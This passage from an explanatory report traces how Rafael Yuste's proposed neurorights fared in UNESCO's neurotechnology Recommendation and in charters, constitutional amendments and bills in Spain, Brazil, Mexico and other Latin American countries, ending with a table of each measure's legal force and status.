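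Applying strict rules to more than brain recordings closes a loophole. Otherwise, a company that wanted to know when its customers were anxious could avoid the rules by using a smartwatch. But the broader rules could also apply to a very large number of ordinary products, many of which regulators have never thought of as neurotechnology.

The wider definition also weakens the claim that neural data are special. De Lora doubts that they deserve separate treatment, and the Recommendation partly supports him, since its rules cover a heartbeat because of what someone infers from it. Yuste's concern about what a recording might reveal still applies, but it becomes an argument for protecting mental privacy from every kind of sensor.

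### The five neurorights in the text

Of the rights Yuste proposed, mental privacy gets the strongest support in UNESCO's texts. The first draft calls it fundamental to dignity, identity and agency, and the summary of the final text warns that collecting neural data without consent could violate it. But the draft treats mental privacy as part of the existing right to privacy.

The draft protects free will under other names, as freedom of thought and "self-determination". It uses the second term to mean a person's right to accept, refuse or stop using neurotechnology. Genser and colleagues had interpreted the covenant's right to self-determination in much the same individual sense, but UNESCO's use of the word does not change what the covenant means.

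Personal identity gets weaker protection. The draft lists it among the ethical principles and asks states to ensure that researchers study how devices affect a user's sense of self. That would help people with brain stimulators mostly by producing better warnings for future patients.

Protection from bias fared better at UNESCO than at the Human Rights Council. The expert group wanted developers to test their algorithms rigorously for bias and states to stop employers from using neural data to discriminate against job applicants. But it would still let employers use such data in hiring where it was directly relevant to the job.

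Of Yuste's proposals, fair access to mental augmentation changed the most in UNESCO's Recommendation. Yuste wanted enhancements to be distributed justly. Under the Recommendation, states should promote fair access to neurotechnology worldwide, but the priority is health and the common good. For enhancement, governments need only ensure that their policies do not worsen inequality or lead to discrimination. A state could meet this standard by allowing hardly any enhancements.

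The word "neurorights" does not appear in the first draft or in the UK National Commission's summary of the final text, although the bioethics committee had used it throughout its 2021 report. Audrey Azoulay, who led UNESCO during the negotiations, did use the word, if Green's self-published essay *Neurotechnology Ethics Framework* quotes her accurately: "There can be no neurodata without neurorights."

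### Reactions and first steps

The Recommendation does not amend any treaty, so it does less than Yuste was asking for when it was adopted. In an interview published that month, he told Colado (2025) that international human rights treaties must advance along with science and technology.

Green doubts that the adoption is the victory for human rights it appears to be. The most obvious objection is that nobody can enforce the text. UNESCO has responded by promising to help governments review their policies and draw up plans suited to their own priorities, as it did after adopting a similar recommendation on artificial intelligence in 2021. Smedley (2025), writing for the UK National Commission, says that UNESCO is helping more than 80 countries turn "these principles" into national law. The figure seems to refer to the 2021 recommendation, and it counts countries receiving help, not laws passed.

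Some provisions could also be criticized as speculative. The expert group wanted to ban the use of neurotechnology to advertise to people in their sleep, and the final text still lists marketing during sleep and dreams among the practices that states should address. A ban would do little harm if nobody advertises this way, but it would not do much to protect people whose headsets already collect their data.

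Early follow-up has been more explanation than regulation. In March 2026 the Canadian, German and UK National Commissions for UNESCO presented *The Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2026), their joint summary for policymakers, companies and the public. It turns the Recommendation into lists of possible measures for medicine, consumer products, work and children, but it doesn't commit any of the three governments to adopting them. UNESCO's members had one year, until November 2026, to put the Recommendation before their own authorities.

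The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. This will have little legal effect, because the Recommendation would not have bound the country anyway. But the US government will no longer have to report on what it has done to implement it, and campaigners there will lose a commitment they could have held the government to. American companies that sell headsets abroad will still have to follow any laws that other countries base on the Recommendation.

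## What came of neurorights in Spain, Brazil, Mexico and elsewhere?

Of these three countries, only Brazil has a binding neurorights provision, and it covers a single state, Rio Grande do Sul. Spain has a digital rights charter, but it is unenforceable. Mexican legislators have proposed two constitutional amendments and a general law since 2023, but none appears to have passed. Several of these texts clearly draw on Yuste's ideas, though the evidence that he or the Neurorights Foundation helped shape them comes mostly from him and the foundation.

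### Spain's Digital Rights Charter

The Spanish government published its Digital Rights Charter in July 2021. The last section, number XXVI, deals with neurotechnology. Under its first paragraph, as Herrán Ortiz explains in *A vueltas con los neuroderechos* (2023), the law "may" regulate the use of neurotechnology on people in order to:

- preserve each person's control over their identity and their freedom to make decisions;
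- keep brain data secure and under control;
- protect physical and mental integrity when people use devices that connect them to machines;
- keep bias out of the data that the technology uses.

Under the second paragraph, the law "shall" set the conditions for uses beyond therapy, such as enhancing the abilities of healthy people, within the limits of dignity, equality and non-discrimination. All five neurorights are recognisable in the section, but they are aims for future legislation, not rights a person could claim in court.

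The choice between "may" and "shall" matters little in practice, because the Charter is not legally binding. According to its introduction, it does not aim to create new fundamental rights. The presidency of the Council of State, the government's senior advisory body, has urged ministers to turn the Charter into an organic law, which would be binding. Parliament had already missed one opportunity to legislate, since its 2018 data protection law has a title on digital rights but does not cover neurotechnology.

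In a 2026 article on the government's open data portal, datos.gob.es, the law professor Ricard Martínez writes that Yuste's proposal inspired the Charter's treatment of neurorights. The portal makes him solely responsible for the article's views, so this isn't an official acknowledgement. Herrán Ortiz, who is sceptical of neurorights, writes that the Charter's guarantees cover the areas Yuste had identified. Together, the two sources are good evidence that Yuste's ideas influenced the Charter, though neither describes him as taking part in the drafting.

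### Yuste's testimony to the Spanish Senate

On 16 December 2024 Yuste was the first speaker in a Senate committee's study of artificial intelligence. He told the senators that his early contacts about regulation in Spain had come to nothing (Senado, *Diario de Sesiones*, 2024). In this account he did not mention the Charter, which suggests that he saw little practical value in it.

He said that he and the Spanish Data Protection Agency had explored extending the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to brain data, but that the agency thought it impossible to get every member state to agree. In February 2024 the lower house's science advice office had invited him to discuss neurotechnology with deputies. Everyone agreed that Spain should act, he said, but as far as he knew nothing had happened.

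Yuste did not ask for a constitutional amendment. His father, a former parliamentary lawyer, had told him that trying to get one in Spain would be madness. He suggested two alternatives:

- **A data law:** Parliament could add a legal definition of brain data to Spain's privacy law and give such data the protection that sensitive personal data already have. Colorado and California had passed laws of this kind that year.
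- **A medical law:** Parliament could classify all neurotechnology as medical, so that a health regulator would have to approve every device. Chile's bill follows this model, but Yuste said no country had yet completed such a law.

The data law would be simpler, but it would mostly govern what companies do with recordings. The medical law would also cover devices that alter brain activity, though a meditation headband would then have to go through an approval process designed for treatments.

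When asked whether the world needed a new charter of human rights, Yuste said the best solution would be a new treaty and an international agency like the one for atomic energy, but that this would be extremely difficult to achieve. His more cautious requests since 2022 therefore seem to reflect what he thought governments would accept, rather than a change in what he wanted.

The Basque senator Mario Zubiaga asked why anyone would need to enter the brain when Instagram can already use its users' behaviour to predict what they want. Yuste conceded that social media was a serious privacy problem, but argued that access to the brain would be much worse because it could reveal things people do not know about themselves. His argument is about future devices, and Zubiaga's comparison is harder to dismiss for the headsets now on sale, which Yuste described to the senators as "not very powerful".

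### Why Spanish jurists object to new rights

Herrán Ortiz calls neurorights a "legislative whim", unnecessary and premature at the current stage of the science. She argues that their advocates define them too vaguely for a court to apply, and that existing rights can already protect the same interests. In her view, freedom of thought covers cognitive liberty, data protection covers mental privacy, the right to psychological integrity covers mental integrity, and the free development of personality covers identity. She asks what a right to mental privacy would guarantee that data protection law does not, or could not in future.

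Herrán Ortiz, writing in April 2023, thought Chile's constitutional amendment added little to the rights already in the article it amended. Later that year, according to Yuste's testimony, the Chilean Supreme Court upheld a claim based on the amendment and made an American headset company delete a customer's brain data. But Spaniards can already ask a company to erase their personal data under the GDPR, so the ruling is weaker evidence that Spain needs a new right.

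European law also deals with some of the abuses Yuste describes. *Neurorights*, a Spanish government page on futuros.gob.es, notes that the EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and subliminal manipulation. An employer who copied the Hangzhou factory's emotion-tracking helmets would probably break that law. Martínez adds that the GDPR requires developers to assess the risks to people's rights before processing sensitive data, though he would welcome further rules on neurotechnology.

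The weak point in existing law is how it classifies neural data. The GDPR gives extra protection to listed categories such as health data, but a recording from a gaming headset does not clearly belong to any of them. Yuste's proposed data law would settle how to classify such recordings without creating a new right. On this issue, he and his Spanish critics are closer than the dispute over neurorights suggests.

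They differ more on enhancement. Yuste told the senators that people will inevitably use neurotechnology to improve their minds. Herrán Ortiz would allow neurotechnology only to restore lost or impaired abilities, and Spain's Bioethics Committee wanted the Charter to prohibit all non-therapeutic uses. Taken literally, the Committee's proposed ban would cover games and meditation aids as well as memory enhancement.

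Regional bodies have been more receptive. In February 2023 the Valencian Council of Culture issued a non-binding declaration in support of adding Yuste's five neurorights to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2025 Cantabria introduced what futuros.gob.es describes as the first European legislative proposal to protect neural data explicitly. Nothing on the page indicates that the proposal has become law.

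### Brazil's state amendment and stalled federal proposal

Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, added neurorights to its constitution on 20 December 2023. Yuste told the Spanish senators that the amendment protects brain activity and the information drawn from it, as Chile's does, and also requires companies that use neurotechnology to be transparent. He said sixteen parties supported it unanimously. The amendment is binding within the state, but limited because Brazil's federal constitution has allowed only the federal government to legislate on personal data since 2022.

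Yuste says he discussed the idea with the state's government and parliament. The Neurorights Foundation's *Advocacy* page says that in July 2023 the foundation worked with the state's vice-governor, Gabriel Souza, and Camila Pintarelli, a state attorney from São Paulo, and it includes a photograph of Yuste with both of them. This supports his account of the meetings, but no independent source describes what he contributed to the wording.

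The evidence is better for the federal proposal, PEC 29/2023, which would add the protection of mental integrity and "algorithmic transparency" to the fundamental rights in Brazil's constitution. In *Bill outlines protection for mental privacy in the age of neurotech*, a report for the public news agency Agência Brasil, Rodrigues (2024) writes that the foundation's proposal and Chile's amendment inspired PEC 29/2023, and that Pintarelli helped draft it. Its sponsors also want society to share the benefits of neurotechnology fairly, which is similar to Yuste's concern about augmentation.

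The official record, the Senado Federal's *Proposta de Emenda à Constituição n° 29, de 2023* (2023), dates Brazil's PEC 29 to 13 June 2023. The foundation dates the country's first federal constitutional proposal on neurorights to 12 June 2022. It probably has the year wrong, since the dates are otherwise only a day apart, and its page also gives both 9 March and 10 April 2023 for the same Inter-American declaration. The foundation also says that Senator Randolfe Rodrigues announced an amendment to Article 5 in October 2023. This was probably PEC 29 too, as he is its first signatory.

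Twenty-seven senators from an unusual range of parties signed PEC 29, including members of President Lula's Workers' Party and Hamilton Mourão, who was vice-president under Jair Bolsonaro. Twenty-seven is the minimum, because a third of Brazil's 81 senators must sign a constitutional amendment before the Senate will consider it. To pass, it would need three-fifths of the votes in two rounds in each house.

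The proposal went to the Senate's constitution and justice committee on 26 June 2023. In August 2026 it still had no rapporteur, the member who prepares the committee's opinion. The only entries in its file since it went to the committee are two letters from the Brazilian Bar Institute, sent in October 2024.

Brazil apparently had no other binding measure by the end of 2024, since Rio Grande do Sul was the only Brazilian example on Yuste's list of four places with legal protection for brain activity. The Brazilian scholars Gabardo and Machado (2025) want to go further. In *Neurodireitos como direitos fundamentais*, they argue for recognising neurorights as a separate category of fundamental rights, which Herrán Ortiz opposes in Spain.

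### Three proposals in Mexico

The foundation and its partner, Fundación Kamanau, addressed Mexico's Chamber of Deputies in July 2023. The foundation says this led to a proposal on 1 August to add neurorights to the constitution. The law firm ECIJA (2024) confirms that the Chamber received a proposal that August to amend article 4, which already covers rights such as access to health care. But ECIJA does not link the proposal to the foundation, and reported in May 2024 that it had made no progress.

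Two months later Senator Alejandra Lagunes of the Green Party proposed a general law on neurorights and neurotechnology, the *Ley General de Neuroderechos y Neurotecnologías* (Lagunes Soto Ruíz, 2024). This bill shows Yuste's influence most clearly of the three. In its explanatory statement, she calls the 2021 essay by Yuste, Genser and Herrmann a "base document" for the worldwide debate and lists the essay's five rights. That proves he influenced her reasoning, but not that he helped write the bill.

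The third proposal came from Ricardo Monreal of the governing party, Morena, and 22 other deputies from six parties. According to the Cámara de Diputados' *Análisis técnico preliminar* (2026), they presented it on 19 March 2026 and it went to the committee on constitutional matters. It would add this guarantee to article 4: "Every person has the right to enjoy the exercise and protection of their neurorights."

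The proposal defines neurorights as rights related to the protection of brain activity, personal identity, mental privacy and "cognitive self-determination" when people use neurotechnology. The state would have to prevent, investigate and punish violations, and provide redress. Congress would have a year to pass a general law based on principles that include informed consent and the security of neural data. That deadline indicates that Lagunes's bill had not yet become law.

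Mexico's proposed amendment takes its sentence on regulating neurotechnology and safeguarding brain activity almost word for word from Chile's constitution. It would go further than Chile's amendment, which does not use the word "neurorights", by naming them as rights. Its definition of neurorights leaves out fair access to augmentation, and it covers bias only through a general duty to act against discrimination.

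Yuste's part in the 2026 proposal is hard to establish. His name appears in the explanatory statement (Gaceta Parlamentaria, 2026) in a footnote citing one of his talks. The sponsors cite Herrán Ortiz more often, without mentioning that she opposes new constitutional rights. They also write that Chile passed an implementing law in 2023, but Yuste told the Spanish Senate in 2024 that no country had completed one.

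The foundation also claims a success in Mexico. It says that "Mexican authorities", which it does not name, adopted a Charter of Digital Rights in late 2023 that made neurorights part of a consumer protection strategy. The charter was probably not binding, since ECIJA found in May 2024 that no Mexican law covered neurorights.

### The rest of Latin America

Yuste's ideas also spread through regional bodies that can advise governments but not bind them. The Inter-American Juridical Committee, which advises the Organization of American States on legal matters, adopted a declaration on neurotechnology in August 2021 and ten principles in March 2023. The foundation says it gave expert guidance on both.

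As Lagunes summarises them, the 2023 principles treat neural data as sensitive personal data, require express and informed consent, and call for state oversight and legal remedies. They match Yuste's position on privacy but differ on augmentation, which they would allow only for therapy.

The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, a regional assembly that cannot legislate for its members, followed Yuste more closely. According to Lagunes, its model law includes all five of his neurorights and adds two. One protects people from any intervention in their neural connections, and the other from processes that interfere with their thinking without their knowledge or agreement. The first might rule out useful treatment if a legislature copied it without an exception for consent.

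National bills differ in what they cover. The Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's draft *Ley de Protección de Neuroderechos* (2023) defines neurorights as the protection of human dignity in neurotechnology developed "for therapeutic or medical purposes". Read literally, this would exclude the consumer headsets that worry Yuste most. In Argentina, a 2022 bill would allow brain imaging and other neurotechnology as criminal evidence only with a judge's order and the person's explicit consent. Herrán Ortiz, who describes the bill, does not connect it with Yuste, but it addresses the forced interrogation that Yuste and Genser feared.

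The foundation says that it is working with partners in Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador and Uruguay, and that Yuste has spoken in Uruguay's parliament. It names no bill in any of these countries. Monreal and his co-sponsors mention bills in Colombia, again without crediting the foundation.

The Spanish, Portuguese and Latin American data protection authorities that warned of "brain spying" in June 2026 also called for limits on neurotechnology. According to ElHuffPost, they proposed banning some possible uses, such as creating "digital twins" of dead people. Their document is a recommendation, but many of these authorities, unlike the Juridical Committee, can investigate and fine companies under existing privacy law.

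### Legal force and status

| Measure | Legal force | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Grande do Sul constitutional amendment, 2023 | Binding in the state | Adopted December 2023 |
| Spain's Digital Rights Charter, section XXVI, 2021 | Not binding | Published July 2021 |
| Valencian Council of Culture declaration, 2023 | Not binding | Issued February 2023 |
| Cantabria's proposal on neural data, 2025 | None unless passed | Apparently still a proposal |
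| Brazil's PEC 29/2023 | None unless passed | In committee without a rapporteur, August 2026 |
| Mexico's proposal to amend article 4, 2023 | None unless passed | No progress by May 2024 |
| Lagunes's general law, Mexico, 2024 | None unless passed | Not law by March 2026 |
| Monreal's proposal to amend article 4, Mexico, 2026 | None unless passed | Sent to committee, March 2026 |
| Mexican digital rights charter, 2023 | Probably not binding | Adopted, according to the foundation |
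| Inter-American declarations, 2021 and 2023 | Not binding | Adopted |
| Latin American and Caribbean Parliament's model law | Not binding | Approved in 2022, according to Lagunes |
| Costa Rica's neurorights bill | None unless passed | Draft with amendments |
| Argentina's bill on brain evidence, 2022 | None unless passed | Under consideration in December 2022 |
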